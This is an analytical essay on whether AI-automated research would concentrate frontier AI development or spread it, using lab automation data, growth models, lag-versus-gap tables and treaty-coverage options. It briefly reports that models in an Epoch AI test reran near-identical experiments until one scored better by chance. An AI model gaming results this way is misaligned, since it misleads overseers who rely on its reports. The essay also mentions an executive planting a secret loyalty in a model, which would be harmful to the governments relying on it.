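# Would AI-automated research concentrate frontier AI development or spread it to many actors?

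## Automated AI research and the meanings of a concentrated frontier

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. People once did all of it, but AI systems now do part of it by writing code, running experiments and, less reliably, proposing what to try next. This is called automated AI research, and the term covers every degree of automation, from a programming assistant to a laboratory with no human researchers.

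The results of AI research go into the next generation of AI systems, which then take on more of the research. Some people expect this loop to reduce frontier development to one or two companies, while others expect many more companies to reach the frontier. The frontier is the highest level of general AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time, including in unreleased models. Unreleased models matter in practice because companies often use new models for their own research before the public sees them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding from an expert workshop held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

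Both expectations depend on compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a chip.

### What AI research consists of, and which parts AI systems now do

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn mathematics faster if it trained on its own corrected mistakes. To test this, she writes code, collects or generates data, and tries the change on a small model, which is cheap to train. She watches the experiment for crashes, works out whether any improvement is real or due to chance, and decides what to try next. Ideas that work in these tests go into a full training run, the long computation on thousands of chips that sets a new model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

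*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Design includes writing code and gathering data. Toner and colleagues rank the same tasks by difficulty, with software and hardware engineering the easiest, followed by running experiments, generating ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. This ranking matches fairly well how far each kind of task has been automated.

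Automation has gone furthest in engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's own work, reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and more code does not mean proportionally more research. Automation is also uneven within engineering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer to complete a task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but they failed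 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

The best AI systems have overtaken people on experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it does not carry over to real training runs, but the comparison between models and people on the same task is still informative.

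Evidence about judgement is thinner. Anthropic's staff picked 129 moments from real working sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The sample favours the models because it consists of human missteps. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time.

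Two tests of whole research projects suggest different conclusions. In the first, which Anthropic published in April 2026, agents based on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-size models.

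In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report the second test, which they ran for the research organisation Epoch AI. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new training technique, then compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains after adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models had rerun near-identical experiments until one scored better by chance, so a person had to check everything they reported. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper still fell short of its results, which suggests that models have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. The results differ from those of Anthropic's project partly because that project used a week of two people's work as its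 baseline, while Epoch AI used a finished, published method.

### Partial and full automation

Under full automation, AI systems carry out the entire research process, from choosing a direction to producing the finished model. Under partial automation, people keep some of the work, which at present is mostly choosing goals and judging results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports usage data consistent with this division of work. Agent use at OpenAI rose across the stages of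 research between January and August 2026, but agents still rarely did high-level planning.

How automated a company looks depends heavily on what one counts. Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, but the share of the company's research and development that Claude "leads" was 26%, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Either figure alone would give readers the wrong idea of how automated Anthropic is.

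It is disputed whether partial automation will become full automation. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He argues that most progress in the field comes from scaling up something that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI systems are already good at this work. His forecast therefore does not depend on their becoming brilliant. An obvious objection is that the remaining human part, deciding what is worth doing, may matter most.

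Toner and colleagues found that participants at their workshop talked past one another because they had different pictures of the process in mind, and set out four of them. In one, each round of automation speeds up the next until progress explodes. In another, automation spreads just as far but each improvement is harder to find than the last, and capabilities level off. The "expanding pie" picture has people continually discovering new kinds of work that AI systems cannot yet do. The remaining picture borrows Amdahl's law from computer science, which has a simple formula. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

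1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With 80% of the work going ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. However quick that 80% becomes, the whole can never exceed five times its old speed, because the other 20% still takes as long as it did. Anthropic has already run into a version of this, with human review of code becoming a bottleneck once Claude produced so much of it.

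The workshop also found that data may not settle the matter in advance. People who expect a plateau can dismiss any newly automated task as one of the easy ones, and people who expect an explosion can say better tools will remove any obstacle.

The distinction affects who reaches the frontier. While people supply the judgement, a rival can hire them away, or they can leave to found their own company. Such moves matter much less under full automation, because a rival cannot gain a developer's compute by hiring its staff. Anthropic expects that the pace of progress would then depend on the compute available to AI systems and on how quickly they find more efficient methods.

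### Two predictions about the frontier

The argument for concentration is that the leading developer has the best AI systems for doing research, because it built them. It uses its newest model internally for months before anyone else can, so its research goes faster than its rivals' and it gets the next model sooner, which widens its lead again. If research automation becomes a large part of a company's competitive edge, the company also has a reason to hold back its best model for longer, and Toner and colleagues suggest that outsiders watch for this. Rivals would then work with older tools, fewer chips, or both. If this continued long enough, it would leave one or two developers with compounding leads. That outcome depends mainly on how much research gains speed up further research, and economists' models of accelerating research give different answers depending on the strength of that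 effect.

The prediction of spread starts from the same acceleration, but holds that many developers will before long be able to do whatever the leader can do today. Better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and they spread through papers, departing staff and independent rediscovery. Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to acquire abilities for far less than they originally cost to develop. Some developers release open weights, which means they publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Automation also lets small companies rent research labour by the hour. New entrants are already trying to automate AI research. Clark mentions Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that raised $500 million for this purpose, and Mirendil, which has a similar aim.

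Both predictions are consistent with automated research speeding up AI development. They differ on who ends up with the gains and how quickly those gains spread beyond the developer that made them.

### Whom an international rule must cover

The covered parties of a rule are the states, companies and other actors that it must bind in order to work. Many rules lose little when one party is left out, since a safety standard that nine out of ten developers observe still makes those nine safer. But one missing party can undo a limit on AI development for everyone, because whoever carries on while the rest pause could take the lead. Each party that suspects a gap in the coverage also has a reason to stay out. Anthropic, which says it would like the world to have the option of a pause, argues that a meaningful one would require several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several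 countries, to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. Negotiators and inspectors therefore need to know which parties a limit must cover.

Drafters usually pick the parties in one of four ways. The simplest is to list companies by name. Each listed company knows that the rule applies to it, and nobody has to measure anything, but the list goes out of date. Until it is revised, it leaves out any start-up that was unknown at the signing, and it may leave out a new company founded by a listed company's staff.

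A compute threshold applies to any model or developer above a stated amount of training compute. Legislators have already written such thresholds into law. Training compute is a useful measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, and large amounts of it leave traces in chip purchases and electricity bills. But compute is only an input to capability. If next year's methods reach the same capability with a third of the compute, a developer can build the kind of model that worried the drafters and stay below the threshold.

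With a capability test, the rule applies to any developer whose model can do a specified task, such as carrying out a research project from start to finish. This comes closest to what the drafters are worried about, but it is also the most demanding option for testers, who need access to models before release and a test that remains informative as models improve. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs of their ladder, ideation and strategy, and said that realistic ones would probably require copies of a company's own code, data and past experiments.

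The remaining approach defines the parties by geography, as the states that host large data centres, and holds each government responsible for what happens on its territory. This suits treaties, since states rather than companies sign them, and buildings that draw as much power as a city are hard to hide. But Anthropic points out that the training runs inside them are far easier to conceal than missile silos. The host state may also have little connection to the developer, since a data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from a second and train a model for a customer in a third.

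A compact list works when there are three serious developers that everyone can name, but not when there are forty. To say which of these situations automated research is bringing about, we first have to define what we are counting.

### Five things that "concentrated" can mean

The most common meaning of a concentrated frontier is that few companies have a model, released or not, at or near the highest level yet reached. The same scores on the same day give a count of one company or half a dozen, depending on how close to the highest level a model must be to count as "near".

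In a second sense, concentration depends on how many developers can reach a fixed level of capability, such as matching the best model of 2025 or breaking into a defended computer network without human help. This number tends to rise over time as methods improve, and it can rise even while nearly all developers are falling further behind the frontier.

Suppose that in January the frontier is a score of 100 on some test, and only three companies have reached it. Over the following year, one of them automates its research and reaches 130, while the other two reach 115. A dozen newcomers reach 100 with the help of cheaper training and distillation. The frontier now has one developer instead of three, but fifteen developers have reached at least 100. Concentration has risen at the frontier and fallen at level 100 in the same year.

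"Concentrated" can also describe the supply of AI services, meaning the companies that run models for paying customers. Open weights allow many companies to supply a model even if few develop models. One developer may train a popular model, and fifty hosting companies may sell access to it. The market for services then looks competitive, although all fifty companies sell the same model and depend on its developer to publish the next one.

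Control can also become concentrated inside a company, which is easy to overlook because counts of companies do not measure it. Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves radically fewer human researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could fall to a handful of people with few internal or external checks. This could happen without anyone planning it, because research staff are very expensive, AI systems are cheaper and may come to do the work better, and a company that keeps its staff out of loyalty risks losing to one that does not. With each researcher who leaves, the company loses somebody who might have objected in a meeting, refused an instruction or gone to a regulator. Today, an executive who wanted to build a secret loyalty into a model that governments rely on would have to get it past dozens or perhaps hundreds of colleagues, but in a largely automated company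 the executive might need the consent of only three. A small group is also easier for an outsider, possibly a government, to bribe, threaten or replace.

This may not happen. Automation sometimes raises the value of each remaining worker, and companies then hire more of them, at least for a while. Researchers whom AI frees from routine coding could spend the time on oversight, and a company could assign AI systems to audit its own decisions, though nothing obliges it to. The two kinds of concentration can also move in opposite directions. If the frontier grows from two companies to six while research staff per company falls from 1,000 people to 20, the number of developers triples but the number of people doing frontier research drops from 2,000 to 120.

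Finally, concentration can refer to the ownership of compute. A few firms may own most of the world's AI chips and rent them to many different developers who compete fiercely with one another. Or governments and many mid-sized firms may each own a moderate number of chips, with only one of them holding enough in one place to train at the frontier. Concentrated ownership of compute would matter more under full automation than it does today, because chips would do the work that researchers do now.

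Drafters who use a list of companies depend on how many developers are at the frontier. Those who use a capability test depend on how many developers can reach a fixed capability level, and those who work through host states depend on where the chips are. One of these measures may change without the others, so saying that AI is "becoming more concentrated" is of little use to drafters unless they know which measure is meant.

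### Lag and capability gap

There are two ways to measure how far a follower is behind the leader at the frontier. The lag is the number of months the follower takes to reach a capability level after the leader does. The capability gap is the difference between their capabilities on the same day. In ordinary speech people use the two interchangeably, which is harmless while the leader's pace is constant, because the gap is then the pace multiplied by the lag.

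The leader's pace has increased. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on the organisation's capability index rose almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the two before. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, estimates that the company's recent progress was about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build AI systems.

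Suppose a leader gains one point a month on some index, and a follower repeats each of the leader's steps exactly four months later. When the leader is at 100, the follower is at 96. The leader's pace then doubles to two points a month.

| Months since the pace doubled | Leader | Follower | Lag (months) | Capability gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 104 | 98 | 4 | 6 |
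| 4 | 108 | 100 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 116 | 108 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 124 | 116 | 4 | 8 |

For the first four months, the follower advances at the leader's earlier, slower pace, so the gap grows by a point a month. Then the follower speeds up too, and the gap settles at eight points, twice its original size, even though the follower has stayed four months behind throughout.

The arithmetic applies to a measured trend as well as to the invented index. Anthropic reports that the length of task that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven before. A follower that stays four months behind the leader could handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader's under the old trend, but only half as long under the new one.

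The example also assumes, questionably, that the follower eventually doubles its pace too. Copying might allow that. But if the follower keeps to one point a month, then after a year it stands at 108 and the leader at 124. The gap is 16 points, and the leader passed 108 eight months earlier, so the lag has also doubled. A lag that holds steady while the leader accelerates is therefore some evidence for the prediction of spread, because it means followers are speeding up as well.

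The table supports the opposite reading equally well. One analyst could report that the follower is still four months behind, as it always has been, and conclude that nobody is pulling further ahead. Another could report that the leader's advantage on any given day has doubled within four months, as expected if AI development is concentrating. Both would be describing the same two developers correctly. A third could count the developers that have passed level 100, find more of them every quarter, and conclude that AI is spreading.

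In practice the measurements are rougher than this, because outsiders mostly see released models. If a leader starts keeping its best model private for six months instead of two, followers will appear to be catching up in published scores even though they may be falling further behind.

The more useful measure depends on the rule. If a rule applies to a fixed capability, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon, governments can use the lag to estimate how long they have between the first developer reaching that capability and the next. If the aim is to prevent any one developer from overpowering the rest, the capability gap is more useful, since four months of warning may help very little.

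## The argument that a research lead compounds

The capability gap between a leader and a follower can double even if the follower stays four months behind, because the leader speeds up first. People who expect automated research to concentrate frontier development think it would make this happen repeatedly. Their argument needs four premises.

Premise 1: Better AI does better AI research.

Premise 2: The leading developer has the best AI first.

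Premise 3: Gains in AI speed up research faster than new ideas get harder to find.

Premise 4: Followers do not receive the leader's gains.

Conclusion: The leader's advantage keeps growing.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that small differences in developers' technical skill could lead to large differences in their power. Some of the argument's four premises are better supported than others.

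### Whether better AI does better research

Fairly direct evidence supports premise 1. The best models already beat skilled people at speeding up training code, and they have become better at choosing the next step when a researcher has gone wrong. A still better model would very likely be more useful.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automation leads to faster progress. He distinguishes between delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process and making faster progress, and argues that none of these guarantees the next. He points to programming, where many people expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point, but they ship software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work that falls between well-specified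 tasks, so they would remain a bottleneck. He also worries that researchers who all consult the same few models will end up with the same ideas.

This is a good objection to treating the share of AI-written code as a measure of research speed. But premise 1 requires much less than full automation, and developers are allocating resources as if the premise were true. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this growth as evidence of the agents' rising value. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments. It may have misjudged the tradeoff, but it knows more about the benefits than outsiders do.

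Some people who expect the fastest progress also accept part of the objection. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

Another problem is that AI may improve at only some tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help in finding more efficient algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so a leader could pull far ahead at tuning its own training code while its general capability, which defines the frontier, grew at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They also say that narrow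 progress could spill over into broad capabilities, for example if an AI system optimising for benchmarks discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

### Whether the leader has the best AI first

Premise 2 is almost true by definition at any given moment, since the leader is whoever has the most capable AI. But the argument only works if the same company keeps the most capable AI through many rounds of improvement, which is harder to guarantee.

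The amount of AI research a developer can do depends on how many copies of its model it can run as well as on how good the model is. A follower whose software is half as efficient but which has twice as many chips can use the same amount of AI labour. Whether a lead lasts also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, from a better model to the better model it helps to build. Ord calls this the generation time and argues that growth models have neglected it. A company that needs six months for each round could lose its lead to one that starts slightly behind and needs three.

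A defender of the premise can answer that the leader gets to use its newest model first, so a follower must be better at something else to overtake it, and by a wider margin as the lead grows. This is right if the lead does grow, which depends on premise 3.

### A growth model for premise 3

Economists have a standard way to describe research that builds on earlier research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to a developer whose research is fully automated, it reads

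dA/dt = k(AC)^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the developer's software. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. C is compute, so AC is the total AI research labour, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. With λ = 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

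To see when growth speeds up, hold C fixed and collect the powers of A:

dA/dt = kC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Then divide both sides by A, which turns the left side into the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = kC^λ A^(λ−β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If they are equal, growth is steady and exponential. If λ is smaller than β, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls. These cases correspond to the ratio r = λ/β being greater than, equal to or less than 1.

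With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is 2 and each doubling of software takes about 16% less time than the one before. Swapping the two values lowers r to 0.5, and each doubling then takes about 19% longer.

Researchers can estimate r from history without knowing λ or β. Suppose human research effort grew at a steady rate n for some years while software improved at a steady rate g. In the Jones model, g can stay constant only if the benefit of extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, which means λn = βg. So g/n equals λ/β. In other words, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, but the threshold of 1 marks the same point.)

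Ord notes that the model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. Ho and Whitfill (2025) make a more critical point about the same feature in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*: unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would hardly change the world.

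The model also omits generation time, the time each round of improvement takes. If r is above 1, the equation implies that software reaches infinity on a definite date, which requires the rounds to shrink towards zero length. Ord argues that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the rounds. The model therefore describes a period of acceleration, which might be long or short.

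### Two developers half a year apart

Suppose two developers have the same methods and the same compute but are completely isolated from each other. Each begins automated research with A = 1 and an initial growth rate of 1 per year, close to the threefold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use for recent algorithmic progress. The follower begins half a year after the leader.

If λ − β = 0.25, as with the values above that give r = 2, the equation's solution is A = (1 − 0.25t)^(−4), where t is the number of years since the developer began. If λ − β = −0.25, the solution is A = (1 + 0.25t)^4.

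| Years since the leader began | Leader's A, r above 1 | Follower's A, r above 1 | Advantage, r above 1 | Leader's A, r below 1 | Follower's A, r below 1 | Advantage, r below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 times | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 times | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 16 | 6.6 | 2.4 times | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 256 | 51 | 5.1 times | 9.4 | 7.0 | 1.3 times |

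The leader's advantage triples in two and a half years if r is above 1 and slowly shrinks if r is below 1. In both cases, the follower reaches each level exactly six months after the leader, because each developer's growth depends only on its own software and compute, so the follower repeats the leader's history.

A 5.1-fold advantage in efficiency does not translate into a 5.1-fold advantage in capability. Cunningham and colleagues find that Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. If efficiency is as useful as compute, the leader would be about 3.5 points ahead at half a year and about 10.5 points ahead at three years. For comparison, one point separates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from Opus 4.8, and 16 points separate Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. The gap would therefore grow from a few minor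 releases to about two-thirds of the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

The example supports only part of what people usually mean by a compounding lead. Returns above 1 widen the capability gap but don't change the lag, which is the time the follower takes to reach the leader's earlier levels. The lag grows only if the two developers differ in something besides their starting dates.

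Unequal compute could make the lag grow. If the follower has a quarter of the leader's chips, and λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25 as before, its research runs at half the leader's speed, since 4^0.5 = 2. The leader reaches A = 16 after two years. The follower needs four years and starts half a year late, so it reaches that level two and a half years after the leader. The lag would also grow with r below 1. Anyone who predicts that followers will drop out therefore has to explain why their resources would differ from the leader's, which r alone cannot explain.

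The gap also cannot keep widening forever. The formula puts the leader at infinity in year four, but before then the leader would run into the shortest possible training run, a shortage of data or a limit on software efficiency. The follower would reach the same limit six months later and catch up if neither found a way past it. What the leader could do in the meantime with an advantage of five times or more may matter more than whether the follower eventually catches up.

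### What the estimates of r are worth

Eth and Davidson (2025) proposed estimating r for AI software by counting how many times software doubled each time the number of human researchers doubled. They argued that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI had automated the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025) extended this work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by simulating how fast progress would become.

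Their estimate starts with what they consider the best data, Epoch AI's study of how efficiently developers could train image-recognition models. They then adjust the estimate five times.

| What Davidson and Houlden take into account | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
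| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would no longer grow | 3 |
| Researchers would have no new, larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Because every step involves judgement, they treat r as uncertain by a factor of three either way, from 0.4 to 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, a little under 60% of that range lies above 1, which is why they say progress will "probably" accelerate. That conclusion depends directly on how wide they made the range and where they centred it.

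The simulation needs three more inputs. The first is how much software progress initially speeds up once AI can fully automate AI research, which Davidson and Houlden define as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. From surveys of researchers and simple calculations, they estimate that progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The second is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they put at 6 to 16 factors of ten. The third is how much is lost when many AI researchers work in parallel.

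They draw values for all four at random many times. In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress at recent rates fit into one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years do. Compute stays constant throughout, and since they attribute half of recent progress to compute, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

This second 60% figure is not the probability that r exceeds 1, because a run can pass the three-year mark without any further acceleration. An eightfold speed-up of software is already equivalent to four years of recent progress per year.

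The size of the initial speed-up also matters more for the capability gap than r does. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, λ − β is about 0.05. With an initial growth rate of 1, the gap between the two developers would then widen only from 1.66 times at half a year to 1.79 times at year three. But if r is exactly 1 and both developers speed up eightfold when they automate, six months apart, the six-month lead produces a gap of e^4, or about 55 times, instead of 1.6 times. So a leader could open a very large gap through a single large speed-up, even if its growth rate never rose again.

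Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in the specific numbers. Ho and Whitfill explain why such numbers deserve little faith. Earlier estimates measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field, but ideas cross between fields. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the effort behind language models. To measure the output of research, researchers have little more than an average rate of improvement over several years. With such data, Ho and Whitfill found central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, with the highest for language models. But the uncertainty is very large, and across the three fields taken together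 the estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using a different measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. Expressed as continuous yearly rates, compute grew at about 1.3, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, research effort grew at about 1.15, which puts r just below 1. That estimate applies when staff and compute grow together. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while compute for experiments stays fixed, only the staff third of the input grows, so Ho and Whitfill cut every estimate of r to a third of its value, which puts all of them below 1.

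Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller correction for the same problem, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so developers have never been able to run many more of them, even as compute grew. Replacing that step with Ho and Whitfill's cut to a third, and leaving the others alone, already brings r to 0.75 before the last adjustment. The predicted acceleration therefore depends on how much researchers need more experimental compute, which nobody has measured well. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams random compute budgets to find out.

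The growth of a whole field also does not show what a single isolated company would achieve. OpenAI has often drawn on academic research, and academic researchers would not become more productive just because OpenAI automated its own work.

### Naam's objection that the loop is too weak

The best-known recent case against premise 3 is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* by the writer Ramez Naam (2026). Naam agrees that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects extremely rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology. But he denies that this progress would run away, even if AI systems did all the research. He calculates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

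Naam argues that AI is already superhuman at certain narrow tasks, but that real research is harder than the benchmarks and large numbers on them bring sharply diminishing returns in practice. He also argues that developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace of progress, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. In terms of the growth model, he thinks that β is large and that extra AI labour adds less than its quantity suggests.

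Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* supports the second half of this. It argues that AI will become central to AI development, but that friction will weaken the self-improvement loop, because adding agents and compute to a problem also adds loss and repetition. This would mean a low λ.

Naam's calculation draws on a model by Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies three numbers: how much software improves for a given increase in research effort, how much research effort increases with AI capability, and how much capability increases with better software. If the product is greater than 1, progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, and the third at 6.5. One more point on Epoch AI's index must therefore add at least 15% to research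 productivity for the product to exceed 1.

It is harder to say how much AI has added to research productivity so far. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the feedback loop between better models and faster research was not self-sustaining over that period.

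Naam and the economists agree about the recent past but disagree about the size of the shortfall. Taken at face value, the 9% is a little over half of what the loop needs. With the other numbers unchanged, a loop five to ten times too weak would add only 1.5% to 3% per point, which is equivalent to AI making researchers about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the whole period. That could be right. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

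The best reply to Naam is that the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and an average over 16 points hides this. An estimate that the loop was too weak between early 2025 and mid-2026 may therefore be weak evidence about 2028. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists review the reasons acceleration might not last, including shortages of data, compute and experiments. They find the evidence for none of them overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

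The result also depends on which inputs are used. Cunningham and colleagues list, but do not use, an estimate that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. If that estimate replaced the threefold figure, the loop would need only about 7% per point, so the reported 9% would be enough. But if OpenAI's 100-fold shift towards coding agents is typical, research effort has probably grown faster than threefold, which raises the requirement again. Because one reasonable substitution can change the answer, the calculation does little to settle the dispute between Naam and his opponents.

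Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that in November METR attributed about 80% of the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. This is acceleration, though not necessarily runaway. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a related model to show why runaway and ordinary acceleration are hard to tell apart. More staff and chips can produce fast progress even when the loop is not self-sustaining, and a loop that has just become self-sustaining can at first look like ordinary acceleration.

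Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he asks for better data. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's piece on his blog, remained undecided and doubted that the dispute mattered much in practice, because AI was improving so quickly either way. In November, Smith (2026) went further in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, saying that an intelligence explosion may be the wrong frame for discussing AI safety.

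If Naam is right, an isolated leader's advantage would not keep growing by itself. But even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can give whoever automates first a large one-off speed-up, which widens the gap at least for a while.

### When the leader's knowledge leaks

The two developers in the example learned nothing from each other, as premise 4 requires. Real developers try to get close to this. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence for METR's estimate of the company's acceleration because, as Salvaggio recounts, other companies might use it to develop similar techniques. The redaction can be read as evidence both that a leading company guards its research gains and that others could use those gains, since the company would otherwise have no need to guard them.

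Suppose, then, that some of the leader's knowledge reaches the follower, by whatever route. Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's advantage in A, and let g stand for each developer's growth rate from its own research. If the leak closes the gap at a rate m, then

dx/dt = g(leader) − g(follower) − mx

When the gap is small, the difference between the growth rates is about (λ − β)gx, so

dx/dt ≈ [(λ − β)g − m]x

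The gap widens only while (λ − β)g is greater than m. If r is below 1, (λ − β)g is negative, and the leak and the growing difficulty of research both help the follower. If r is above 1, (λ − β)g widens the gap while the leak narrows it, and the outcome depends on how large the leak is.

The next table shows the earlier accelerating case, with λ − β = 0.25, but with a leak from the moment the follower begins. On its own, a leak rate of 0.25 per year would remove about a fifth of x within a year, and a rate of 1 would remove about three-fifths.

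| Leak rate (per year) | Leader's advantage at half a year | Leader's advantage at year three | Lag at year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times | 5.1 times | 6 months |
| 0.25 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 3 months |
| 1 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times | 2 weeks |

A slow leak halves the lag, but the capability gap still grows. With the fast leak, the follower has almost caught up by year three.

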